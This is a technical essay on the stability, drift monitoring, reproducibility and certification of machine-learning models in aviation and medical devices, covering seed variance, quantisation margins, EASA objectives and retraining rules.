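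Other causes of varying results remain on any processor, including atomic additions, timing faults between cores, overheating and bits flipped by radiation. Results can also change from one start-up to the next if the software chooses its kernels by timing them, as some training libraries do. Vosti's designers fixed the kernels in advance and made the program reject any configuration not in the approved set. An embedded program could use the same rule if the aircraft can safely do without the program's output.

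### How an unchanged program becomes less accurate

In drift, g stays the same while its error rate rises. The simplest cause is a change in how often different inputs occur. Suppose a runway detector makes errors on 1% of clear images and 10% of hazy ones. If 5% of the images are hazy, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If the airline moves the aircraft to a region where 30% of images are hazy, the rate becomes 3.7%, although the detector performs as well as before on each kind of image. Haze may be well inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks only whether inputs are within their permitted ranges would not detect the change. This is a practical reason for EASA to include the distribution of conditions in its definition of an ODD.

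The correct answers can also change while the inputs look the same. A helicopter with worn rotor blades needs more power to lift a given weight. A weight estimator trained on helicopters in good condition would therefore overestimate the weight. The error would grow as the blades wore down, even though every input could still be within its usual range.

To distinguish drift from a change in the program, engineers can keep a set of reference inputs with their recorded outputs and replay them regularly. If the outputs still match bit for bit, the program is very probably unchanged, and they should look at the inputs, the sensors and the correct answers. This check is much weaker without repeatability. For the puzzle-solving system of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, two runs would have to differ by more than about five tasks before users could reasonably suspect a change in the provider's model.

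### Monitoring inputs

Input monitoring needs no correct answers, so it can begin on the first day of service. The engineer compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually one parameter at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it reports a change when

gap > 1.36 × √( (n + m) / (nm) )

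where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 recent inputs and 10,000 reference inputs, the limit is 0.045, so the test will often miss a change that affects only 3% of inputs. With a million inputs in each sample, the limit falls to 0.002 and the test reports differences far too small to matter.

Testing more parameters makes a false alarm more likely. If the engineer tests the helicopter network's 14 parameters separately and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% per check. Lowering the rate to 0.36% for each parameter reduces that chance to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. Consecutive measurements from one flight are also strongly correlated, so 1,000 of them carry much less information than the formula assumes.

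Even a clear alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, and the model may still handle them well. With the worn rotor blades, by contrast, the estimates become wrong even though the distribution of each input may hardly change.

### Waiting for the correct answers

Performance monitoring compares the model's outputs with the correct answers, so it cannot detect a rise in the error rate until those answers arrive, and they often arrive late. For example, an operator might learn a helicopter's true takeoff weight only after adding up its fuel, cargo and passenger records.

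The number of labelled cases also limits detection. Suppose an estimate counts as wrong if it misses the true weight by more than a set amount, and 2% of estimates were wrong when the system entered service. The operator needs about 2,000 labelled takeoffs to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. One helicopter making four takeoffs a day would take more than 16 months to collect these. A fleet of 50 would take about ten days, plus the delay before the records are complete.

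Rare errors are much harder to monitor than common ones. Detecting a rise from one error in 10,000 cases to two takes about 120,000 labelled cases. When such errors are serious, the operator can't rely on counting them and needs earlier warning signs, such as disagreement with a second sensor. Repeated checks also produce false alarms, two or three a year for a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

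The labelled cases also have to represent all cases. If staff investigate only the images in which the detector reported a runway, they will never count the runways it missed.

One example of drift monitoring in service involves a model from the software company Epic. Many US hospitals use it to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of the virus. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 because there were too many.

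The alert count was available without waiting for diagnoses and clearly showed that something had changed, but not how much of the increase was error. COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, which can resemble sepsis, so some alerts were probably false. Hospitals had also postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients, more of whom may have needed attention. Separating the two explanations requires confirmed diagnoses for patients with and without alerts.

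## Which conclusions carry from one property to another

Evidence for four of the five stability properties does not establish the fifth, because for each property there is a simple example in which it fails and the other four hold. Since the word "stability" covers all five, a developer can easily present evidence for one as if it supported another.

| The only property that fails | Example |
|---|---|
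| Low run-to-run variability | The training procedure flips a coin and returns f(x) = 0 or f(x) = 1, whatever the data |
| Algorithmic stability | The procedure returns f(x) = 0 if the number of examples labelled "runway" is even, and f(x) = 1 if it is odd |
| Input stability | The procedure always returns f(x) = 1,000,000x |
| Implementation fidelity | The procedure always returns f(x) = 0, but a faulty conversion turns it into g(x) = 1 |
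| Execution repeatability | The procedure always returns f(x) = 0, but the program returns 0 on some occasions and 0.0001 on others, within a fidelity tolerance of 0.001 |

The training procedure in the third row is perfectly stable, because it returns the same steep function whatever the seed or data. But if a sensor misreads x by 0.001, the function's output changes by 1,000. The coin-flipping procedure has the opposite problem: both of its constant models pass every test of input stability, but separate runs often produce different models.

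A repeatable program can also be unstable. Suppose g(x) is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A tester can run it 10,000 times at x = 0.5001 and get 1 every time, but a sensor reading that is 0.0002 too low changes the answer to 0. Repeatability does not imply fidelity either, as the faulty conversion in the table shows.

### Equal accuracy with unequal input stability

Nobody would deploy the models in the table, so the properties might still go together in models that are useful. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested one such link. They trained ten small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run once its accuracy reached 99.4%. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten networks was 0.057 percentage points. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove, for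 100 test images, that no disturbance up to a given size changes the network's decision.

At a disturbance size of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The highest and lowest rates were 83 points apart. A proof about one of these networks is therefore weak evidence of what a verifier could prove about another, even when both are equally accurate.

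The spread depends partly on the disturbance at which Le and Cao measured it. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a disturbance of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A spread of 29 points would therefore result if the certifiable distance varied between networks by roughly 0.001, which is 14% of 0.007. The seed seems to affect that distance only moderately, even though it has a very large effect on the pass rate at one fixed distance. Le and Cao also limited the verifier to five minutes per image, so some networks may have scored badly because they were harder to analyse, not because they were less stable.

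On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the spread was smaller. The standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and 4.9 to 11.8 points for the certified share, depending on the disturbance size. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. The comparison is only suggestive, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas several of the papers used training methods designed for certification, whose results may vary less between seeds.

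### The margin rule

A conclusion can carry from one model to another when a proven limit connects them. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in some region, the trained model's top score leads every other score by at least m. Suppose also that conversion changes each score by at most t anywhere in that region. In the worst case the top score falls by t while a rival rises by t, so the lead is still at least m − 2t. The decision survives conversion if

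m > 2t

If a detector scores "runway" at 0.65 and "no runway" at 0.35, then m = 0.30. With t = 0.05, the worst case is 0.60 against 0.40, and the decision stands. With t = 0.20, the worst case is 0.45 against 0.55, so the decision may change, but only if both errors go in the harmful direction. If engineers can limit the error in the difference between the two scores directly, they can compare that limit, rather than 2t, with m. For a detector with a single score and a fixed threshold, the decision stands if the score is more than t from the threshold.

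*Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) proves a similar rule for networks that compute on encrypted data. Rounding changes a vector of coefficients, and the decisions stay the same if that vector moves by less than m/M, where M is the largest distance between the features of two samples from opposite classes. With m = 0.30 and M = 2, the vector may move by less than 0.15. The guarantee covers only the calibration samples, so it does not establish that the program decides correctly on a new image, or even on a slightly altered calibration image.

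To cover a whole region, t has to be a proven limit there, not just the largest difference found in a test. *QEBVerif* calculates such limits by first tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer, which is quick. If that fails to prove the limit, it solves an exact optimisation problem. In the paper's small worked example, with 4-bit numbers, the largest error is 0.067 when the tool accounts for rounding both the weights and the values between layers, but only 0.044 for the weights alone, so considering only the weights would make t too small.

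For classifiers, *QEBVerif* bounds the error only in the predicted class's score. The margin rule also requires bounds on the other classes' scores, because one of them could rise above the predicted class's score even if that score barely changes. An engineer would have to repeat the analysis for each of the other classes. The paper's experiments used networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, far fewer than a typical camera-based detector has.

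When m is smaller than 2t, the proof about the trained model is no longer enough to certify the quantised network, so engineers have to analyse that network itself. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that accounts for the quantised arithmetic during training and then verifies the quantised network directly.

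Other conclusions transfer in a similar way. In the table, every limit has to hold over the inputs that the conclusion covers.

| Established | Also needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model's top score leads by at least m | Conversion changes each score by at most t, and m > 2t | The inference model makes the same decision |
| A small disturbance changes the trained model's output by at most ε | Conversion changes each output by at most τ | The same disturbance changes the inference model's output by at most ε + 2τ |
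| The trained model has accuracy a | The two models disagree on a share D of inputs from the same conditions | The inference model's accuracy is between a − D and a + D |
| The program is within τ of the trained model on every execution | Nothing | Two executions on the same input differ by at most 2τ |
| The program passed a test on certain inputs | Exact repeatability under flight conditions | It will give the same outputs for those inputs in flight |

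For the helicopter weight estimator, suppose sensor noise changes the trained model's output by at most 20 kg and conversion changes it by at most 2 kg. Then noise changes the inference model's output by at most 24 kg.

### Why a retrained model usually has no such limit

Engineers can expect t to be small for conversion, which tries to reproduce an existing model, but not for retraining, which starts again from the data. If the old model's top score led by 0.30 on some input and the retrained model decides differently, at least one score must have changed by 0.15 or more. A t that covered every input would therefore have to be at least half the old model's largest margin among the inputs where the two models disagree. Two runs of Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer network disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images, so such a t would probably be too large to protect many decisions.

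Simple models are an exception. In the four-point straight-line fit, raising the last label by 1.0 moved the slope by 0.133, so no prediction between x = 0 and x = 4 moved by more than 0.53. That figure can serve as t because the loss has a single lowest point. For deep networks, engineers can sometimes use differential verification to limit how much the outputs of two trained models differ, but only after retraining, and the limit applies only to that pair.

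### Bad seeds and operational risk

Suppose a developer trains 100 models with different seeds. Of these, 97 fail on one input in 10,000 and three fail on one in 100. The average failure rate is

0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.000397

or about four in 10,000. None of the 100 models fails at that rate. The whole fleet carries one model, so in 100,000 landings with one input each, the airline would see about 10 failures or about 1,000, and not the 40 that the average suggests.

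The average does describe the developer's prospects before training. Afterwards, the developer can test the model that will fly. If the test uses 1,000 independent inputs and rejects the model on any failure, the chances of passing are

bad model: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

good model: 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Before the test, a randomly chosen model has a 3% chance of being bad. After a model passes, the chance is about 1.5 in a million. Bad seeds therefore mainly delay the developer. The test also takes time, and it rejects about nine of the 97 good models.

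Coakley and Gundersen instead treat the unusually poor runs that some seeds produce as "tail risk", and warn of catastrophic failures in medicine, finance and autonomous systems. They draw partly on Conditional Value at Risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, typically the worst 5%. In the example above, the worst five models fail on an average of 0.6% of inputs. That figure would matter to someone who had to accept whatever model the next run produced. But Coakley and Gundersen found their poor runs by scoring every model on test data, and a developer could use the same scores to reject those models.

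Their warning applies directly to a system that retrains itself and deploys the result untested, and also to faults that the test cannot detect. If the three bad models failed only in snow and the test contained no snow, they would look as good as the others on those 1,000 inputs. An accuracy test likewise could not have distinguished Le and Cao's networks with high certified robustness from those with low. Coakley and Gundersen did not study input disturbances, so their outlier counts cannot reveal such faults either.

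A test also has little power when the bad models are only slightly worse than the good ones. If the bad models fail on five inputs in 10,000, each has a 61% chance of passing, and the test lowers the chance of having a bad model only from 3% to 2%. These calculations assume that the developer knows the failure rates of both kinds of model. If the developer doesn't know them, 1,000 tests with no failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

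### Choosing the best seed

A developer who has trained 100 models will want to use the one with the best score. If the models are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value.

Suppose 100 runway detectors all have a true accuracy of 95%, and the developer compares them on 1,000 images. Jordan's shortcut formula gives the noise in their scores a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring detector will score about 96.2%, so it would appear to meet a 96% requirement that none of the 100 meets.

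Jordan's experiments show the same effect. Fully trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best of 60,000 scored above 95%. Even if all the networks were equally accurate, the best of that many would score about 95% by chance.

Selecting the best of several trained models gains little when their true accuracies are close. With the spreads Jordan measured for those networks, the best of 100 would score about 0.37 points above the average on the test set, but its true accuracy would be only about 0.02 points higher. Selection helps more when true accuracy varies widely, as it did for the larger BERT model. In both cases the best model's test score overstates its true accuracy on average, so the developer needs a fresh test set to measure it.

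Le and Cao tested whether selection works for certified robustness by splitting their 100 images in half and comparing each network's certified share on the two halves. For the handwritten digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars photographs it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the disturbance size. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the study does not settle whether selection fails on that task.

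They also object that choosing a network by its certified share turns the seed into a setting tuned after validation. This is a good reason to distrust the chosen network's share as an estimate for new images, but the individual proofs remain valid for that network and those images, however the developer chose the network.

A developer who retrains until a model passes the final test can end up with a bad model, even if each test uses new images. A model that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing the 1,000-input test without a failure. If every retrained model is equally bad, the chance that at least one of the first five passes is 90%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many models took the final test, and should require a larger test if there were several.

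### Published certification arguments

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the model. Each certificate names a property, the object it applies to and the evidence for it. They try this on a program that detects malware, for which the property is robustness against attackers who disguise malicious software:

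| Object | What counts as robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No deliberately corrupted examples | Passed |
| Training process | Use of randomised smoothing and adversarial training | Failed, because it used neither |
| Model | Detects more than 95% of disguised malware | Failed, because it detected none |

The scheme distinguishes between the objects but uses the name "robustness against inference-time attacks" for all three properties. It also allows a separate certificate for each object that passes. The training data could therefore receive a certificate for robustness against attacks even if the detector misses every attack in the test. A more precise name for the data property, such as "no corrupted training examples found", would prevent readers from misunderstanding that certificate. The requirement for the training process has a different weakness, because using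 a protective technique does not show that it worked.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, present a fuller argument about a runway detector at the autonomous-flight company Xwing. Their safety analysis allows the detector to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. They made training deterministic and repeatable, but they base the case for certification on the finished model and its tests. They treat full training records as good internal practice and do not infer from repeatable training that the model is safe.

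Their procedure also guards against selection effects. The developers chose the version of the network with the lowest loss on the validation images, so its validation score is probably a little too high. A separate team keeps the certification images, and no landing has images in both the developers' data and the certification data. This separation is worthwhile because Schweighofer and colleagues list leakage between datasets among the common faults they have found in audits.

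Durand and colleagues give two reasons for accepting that conversion may quantise the weights. The conversion is deterministic, and they compute the final performance figures on the converted program. Only the second reason supports their conclusion, because a deterministic conversion could damage the model in the same way every time. Agogino and colleagues likewise call for a check that the converted program preserves performance, generalisation and robustness.

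The numerical part of Xwing's argument is less secure. An algorithm chose simulated approach positions to test, and a fitted model predicted where else the detector would fail. Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm early, at an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, to illustrate what an applicant should do after a poor result. They suggest, among other things, using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit of 0.0001. But if the applicant uses the same results to choose that region and to show that the detector works there, the estimate may be too favourable, as it is for the best of 100 seeds. The applicant should run new tests inside the smaller region.

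The estimate also applies to single positions, but the requirement applies to whole approaches, each of which includes many positions. The argument therefore needs a rule for how many missed frames make a failed approach. Agogino and colleagues note that measures of model performance are not easily related to safety objectives. The real certification images are not enough to establish a low failure rate per approach, because all 3,488 come from nine flights. If each flight made one approach, nine approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 28%.

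### A runway detector's argument, rebuilt

The following argument for an imaginary runway detector combines several of these mistakes. The detector must classify at least 96% of images correctly.

1. Two training runs with the same seed gave identical weights, so the model is stable.
2. Across 100 seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so the detector will behave consistently in service.
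3. The best of the 100 models scored 96.2% on 1,000 images, so it meets the requirement.
4. A verifier proved that its decisions on the test images withstand sensor noise, so the aircraft's program will withstand it too.
5. The program gave identical outputs in 30,000 repeated runs, so it will remain accurate.

All five pieces of evidence may be true, but none of the conclusions follows. Identical weights show that the developer can recreate the model, but its output might still change as steeply as the function 1,000,000x. The spread across seeds compares different models on the same images, whereas in service one model processes different images. The score of 96.2% is the highest of 100 noisy scores. The proof covers the trained model, and extending it to the converted model requires a limit on the conversion error. Identical outputs show that inference is repeatable on those inputs, but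 the outputs could still be wrong.

In the rebuilt version, each claim has its own test and limit. The limits are illustrative, and a real applicant would have to justify each one.

| Claim | Object | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can recreate the model | Training procedure | Train again with the recorded data, seed, software and hardware | Identical weights |
| Other seeds give similar models | Training procedure | Compare ten models on the same images, separately for haze, snow and night | At most 5% disagreement in each condition |
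| No single flight dominates the training data | Training procedure | Leave out one flight at a time and retrain with several seeds | At most 1 point more disagreement than from changing the seed alone |
| Sensor noise rarely changes a decision | Trained model | Run a verifier on 10,000 independent images | A lead of at least 0.30 throughout the noise range for 95% of images |
| Conversion preserves those decisions | Trained and inference models | Prove a limit on the change in each score over the same ranges | At most 0.05 |
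| The program repeats its outputs | Inference model | Repeat inputs 30,000 times under full load and after restarts | No difference in any bit |
| The detector is accurate in its ODD | Inference model | Test the chosen model once on 10,000 new independent images | At least 96.4% correct |
| The detector remains accurate | Inference model in service | Monitor the conditions and check a representative sample against correct answers | Investigate if sampled accuracy falls below 96% |

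The margin rule connects the claims about noise and conversion. A conversion error of at most 0.05 per score can reduce a lead of 0.30 by no more than 0.10, to 0.20, so the proven decisions carry over to the aircraft. The repeatability test justifies running each image only once in the accuracy test. The required score is 96.4% rather than 96% to allow for chance in the sample. The accuracy claim does not depend on the three claims about the training procedure, which describe how the developer made this model and what another run might produce.

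Durand and colleagues consider formal verifiers too slow and too limited for real aerospace models. If the developer cannot prove the claim for this detector, they have to weaken it to match the available evidence. For instance, they could test the converted program with random sensor noise and claim only a limit on how often such noise changes a decision.

If the detector's true accuracy is 95%, as in the example of the 100 seeds, it passes under the original argument and almost certainly fails under the rebuilt one. It would score about 95% on 10,000 new images, and with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, that is far below the required 96.4%.

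## Whether approving a fixed model requires evidence about its training

In the rebuilt argument for the runway detector, the accuracy claim does not depend on the three claims about the training procedure, so an applicant could reasonably ask to leave them out. The aircraft carries one set of weights, which engineers can test directly. Under EASA's objectives LM-07 and LM-11, applicants should still provide evidence about training, but researchers disagree about whether such evidence belongs in an approval.

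### The case for testing only the product

Durand and colleagues argue that an authority needs only the certification dataset and the model's architecture, hyperparameters and weights. With these, the authority can rebuild the model and check that it passes its tests, much as engineers qualify a piece of hardware. The same training data could have produced many different models, so the data do not identify the one on the aircraft.

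Gariel and colleagues also give reasons for treating the model as a black box. New architectures appear too quickly for an authority to approve each one, and requiring interpretable models would exclude some of the best performers. Understanding the inner layers may help a developer find a fault, but the approval concerns how well the whole model performs. They add that the training code finishes running before the flight, so it does not need the runtime guarantees that authorities require of airborne software.

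The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The weights stay fixed in service, and the same input always gives the same output.
- The applicant has listed every operating condition and its expected frequency.
- The certification data match those conditions, and the developers have never seen them.
- Any simulator that supplies extra test cases agrees with real flights.

The detector in Durand and colleagues' example can also do only limited harm. It does not operate the controls, and a separate monitor rejects outputs that are geometrically inconsistent or jump suddenly. The aircraft can compare the result with satellite positioning and radio landing guidance.

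Even this case uses some evidence about training. Durand and colleagues recommend training on every runway where the aircraft will operate, which for Xwing includes runways at 65 airports. They expect good performance in service because the model has already been trained on each runway. An authority could not check from the two items they consider sufficient whether the training data covers every runway. The certification images come from nine flights, which are unlikely to cover 65 airports.

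### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The fact that one dataset can produce many models also supports requiring evidence about training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return models with nearly equal test scores that behave differently under other conditions. The chosen model's test score then gives little information about how it will behave under those conditions.

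Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D is the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. The share of the population infected at the peak is

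1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which is 1.5% for the first pair and 48% for the second. Both fit the early data equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues trained such a model, the starting guess for D determined which forecast they got.

They found the same problem in real medical data. Using the UK Biobank, a large British health database, they built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from a person's genetic variants. Many variants usually occur together, so a model can use any one variant from a cluster with almost the same result. Each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. The models had similar errors on British test patients, but their errors varied far more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. For non-British patients, choosing the model that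 did best on British patients was therefore little better than choosing at random. A standard method of selecting variants did slightly better than random selection on British patients and no better on the rest.

This is strong evidence against relying on a test set that does not match operating conditions, but weaker evidence that an authority needs to know about training. D'Amour and colleagues discovered the differences by testing finished models on non-British patients. A hospital could test the one model it intends to use on data from its own patients, without needing the other 999.

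A fixed list of stress tests may miss a model's particular weakness. In a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer, D'Amour and colleagues shifted all the inputs slightly in a direction chosen to harm one model. That model's error tripled, while the error of independently generated models with the same test score hardly changed. The random choices made in training determine the direction in which each model is weak. Engineers therefore have to search for weaknesses in the specific model they want to approve.

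### When two models measure the same thing

A different objection concerns models that people use as measuring instruments. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls a learned measurement stable if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o, every context c in which the measured quantity keeps its meaning, and every pair of models m₁ and m₂ that could legitimately result from the learning process. The sign ≈ allows for harmless differences of scale, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because the definition compares models, no test of a single model can establish this kind of stability, however thorough the test is.

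Žliobaitė's case study compares two linear models that estimate temperature from an air-quality station's humidity and chemical sensors. Both use the same two humidity readings, but one adds the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the other adds those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained both on the first 60% of the station's records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The models had similar average errors, similarly reliable error ranges and similar sensitivity to added noise, but the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

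A more detailed test of either model could have revealed part of this problem. If T is the true temperature, then

m₁ − m₂ = (m₁ − T) − (m₂ − T)

so when the difference between the models varies with T, the error of at least one of them must vary with T too. Suppose one thermometer reads 1° too high in cold weather and 1° too low in hot weather, and another does the reverse. Their average squared errors are equal, but calculating the errors separately for cold and hot days exposes both faults. The three tests of individual models in the study did not include this one.

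The objection is stronger when nobody can measure the true value independently, as with a severity score for a disease that has no agreed scale. Agreement between separately trained models is then one of the few checks available. The outputs of a runway detector or a helicopter weight estimator, however, can be compared with correct answers. Žliobaitė also accepts that a model can fail the stability condition and still be useful for predictions or decisions. The case study provides little evidence about repeated training runs, because its two models used different sensors.

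### Where direct tests run out

Direct testing becomes less practical as the permitted failure rate falls. Xwing allows at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. Xwing's airline makes more than 400 flights a week, so with one approach per flight it could record that many in about 75 weeks. Durand and colleagues also list functions limited to one failure in ten million approaches. Showing that with the same confidence, at the same pace, would take more than 1,400 years.

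Evidence about training does not fill this gap. Even if a hundred training runs all produce good models, the share of bad models could still be as high as 3%, and showing that the models are similar does not establish a failure rate of one in ten million. Designers have to reach such a low rate by combining the model with other equipment, so that a single wrong output does not cause an accident.

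Repeated training is more useful when the available tests are unlike operation. Suppose a developer has thousands of snowy images from a new region but has not labelled them. Models from separate training runs can process the images anyway. Whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so

average error rate of the two models ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If the models from two training runs disagree on 20% of the snowy images, their average error rate in snow is at least 10%. The developer can see that direct tests in snow are needed, and can start by labelling the images on which the models disagree. The disagreement does not show which model is worse, so the one chosen for the aircraft could be the better of the two.

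Agreement among retrained models is less informative than disagreement, because the models may all have learned the same wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues add that retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models a training procedure could return, so they treat the variation they find as a conservative indication of underspecification.

Deliberate tampering is also hard to detect with ordinary tests. Someone with access to the training data could add images of runways with an unusual marking beside them, all labelled "no runway". The resulting model might work normally until it processed an image with that marking, which the test images are unlikely to contain. Inspecting the data and controlling who can change them are more likely to prevent this.

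The certification scheme by Anisetti and colleagues includes a check for such planted examples. In their malware case, however, the direct test of the model was decisive, because the detector missed every disguised sample. They acknowledge that this test may appear to be the only relevant one, but defend the tests of the data and the training process because users learn from them how each contributed to the result. Here, the absence of protective training helps explain the failure. That explanation is useful to the developer who has to repair the detector, but an authority would reject the detector with or without it.

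### Retrained and updated models

Direct tests of a fixed model are no longer evidence about the product once the developer changes the model's weights. EASA considers four kinds of change to an approved model and specifies which objectives apply again after each.

| Change | Example | Learning objectives | Implementation objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use | A function approved for one airport moves to another | LM-04 to LM-15 | IMP-02 to IMP-11 |
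| New function | A detector of aircraft also has to find drones | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| New development environment | The developer updates the model with a newer training framework | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| New target computer | The same model runs on another processor | None | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |

The closing checks, LM-16 and IMP-12, apply after every change. The last row fits the case for testing only the product, since a new processor does not alter how the weights arose. The third row is much stricter, because a newer version of the training software makes every learning objective apply again, including LM-11, even if the data stay the same. This caution is reasonable, because Summers and Dinneen found that a single rounding difference can produce a model that decides differently on a tenth of its inputs.

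When a model is approved for a new airport and its weights stay the same, tests at that airport are the most useful new evidence. Repeating the whole analysis of the training procedure adds little, unless the developer uses images from that airport to compare the models from the earlier training runs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without submitting a new application. Other changes go through the usual process.

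The FDA cannot test the future models, because they do not exist yet. It has to judge the retraining procedure and the test that each new model must pass. Suppose a manufacturer retrains every month for five years, and 3% of training runs produce a bad model that fails on one input in 100. If it released all 60 models untested, the chance of releasing at least one bad one would be

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ = 84%

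A test on 1,000 new inputs that allows no failures reduces this to less than 0.01%. The release test therefore protects patients far more than a low rate of bad training runs does.

An update can also improve accuracy while introducing many new errors. Suppose the old version of a two-class detector is 95% accurate, the new one is 96% accurate, and their predictions differ on 5% of images (the churn). On 1,000 images, the update corrects 30 errors and makes 20 new ones. Pilots or doctors who have learned when to distrust the old version may not expect the new errors. The manufacturer can find these changes by comparing the two versions on labelled images, without any information about training.

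Developers should keep the inputs on which the previously approved model failed and test the new model on them, because it may repeat those failures. But the theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues suggests that the new model's worst weakness may be elsewhere, so testing it only with attacks designed for the old model is not enough.

The certification dataset also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Durand and colleagues propose that the certification team tell developers only the general kind of failure, such as poor detection at long range, and withhold the images themselves. This slows the decline, but after several rounds of advice and retraining, the developers have still partly adapted the model to that dataset, and a fair test needs images from new flights.

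### Purchased models

The buyer of a trained model often cannot inspect or repeat its training. EASA distinguishes models that the buyer still has to convert from those delivered as a finished program for a particular computer. For both, the buyer must compare the model's functions and operational design domain (ODD) with the new use and disable any functions the aircraft does not need.

EASA allows the buyer to rely on the supplier's documentation for objectives LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11. If the documentation is inadequate, the buyer must meet these objectives. But a buyer who has only the weights cannot retrain the model on altered data. In practice, that buyer can obtain the analysis from the supplier, choose another model, or persuade EASA to accept different evidence.

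LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15 apply to the buyer directly, unless the model comes as a finished program. Some of the objectives fit purchased models imperfectly. Applicants set their limits on variance and stability under LM-02, which does not apply to purchased models. LM-08 still applies, although it requires the model's variance to meet the LM-02 limit. IMP-06 concerns whether the trained model's properties are preserved in conversion. It applies even to finished programs, but a buyer who never receives the trained model has nothing to compare the program with. These details may change, because the proposed European rules were still awaiting responses to public comments when Ryan reported on them in September 2026.

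EASA also requires the buyer to prepare a test dataset. If the supplier does not disclose the training data, the buyer cannot be sure that the model was not trained on the test images. This risk is especially high for public photographs of airports. The buyer can largely avoid it by recording new images after the supplier has frozen the weights.

For medical devices, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by an international group of regulators, is more flexible. It recommends using the existing practices for software of unknown provenance, a category that includes software without adequate development records. The manufacturer should assess the supplier's credibility, the model's origin and version history, and how missing information could affect safety, then add controls such as human oversight. This approach is easier to apply than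 a requirement to analyse training when the training data is secret, but the draft does not specify how much missing information is too much.

IMDRF also warns that a device can get worse because a supplier changes a general-purpose model inside it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the manufacturer may not control when that happens. The case for approving a fixed product starts from the assumption that the product stays fixed, which is then false unless the contract guarantees that the version will not change.

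Many developers buy or download a trained model and train it further. Xwing started its detector from weights trained on ImageNet and COCO, another public collection of photographs, then trained it further on runways. EASA applies all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 to such further training. But repeating only that stage can understate the variation between models, because every run starts from the same weights and the random choices made in producing them stay fixed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated only the further training for one group of 30 image classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 86.2% with a spread of only 0.09 points. That spread does not show how much accuracy would vary if the initial training were repeated as well.

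### Redundant models from separate runs

An aircraft can carry two detectors so that one may catch the other's mistakes. If each misses the runway on 1% of approaches and the misses are independent, both miss it on one approach in 10,000, which would meet Xwing's requirement. Training the same network twice is an easy way to get two detectors, but they fail together much more often than independent detectors would.

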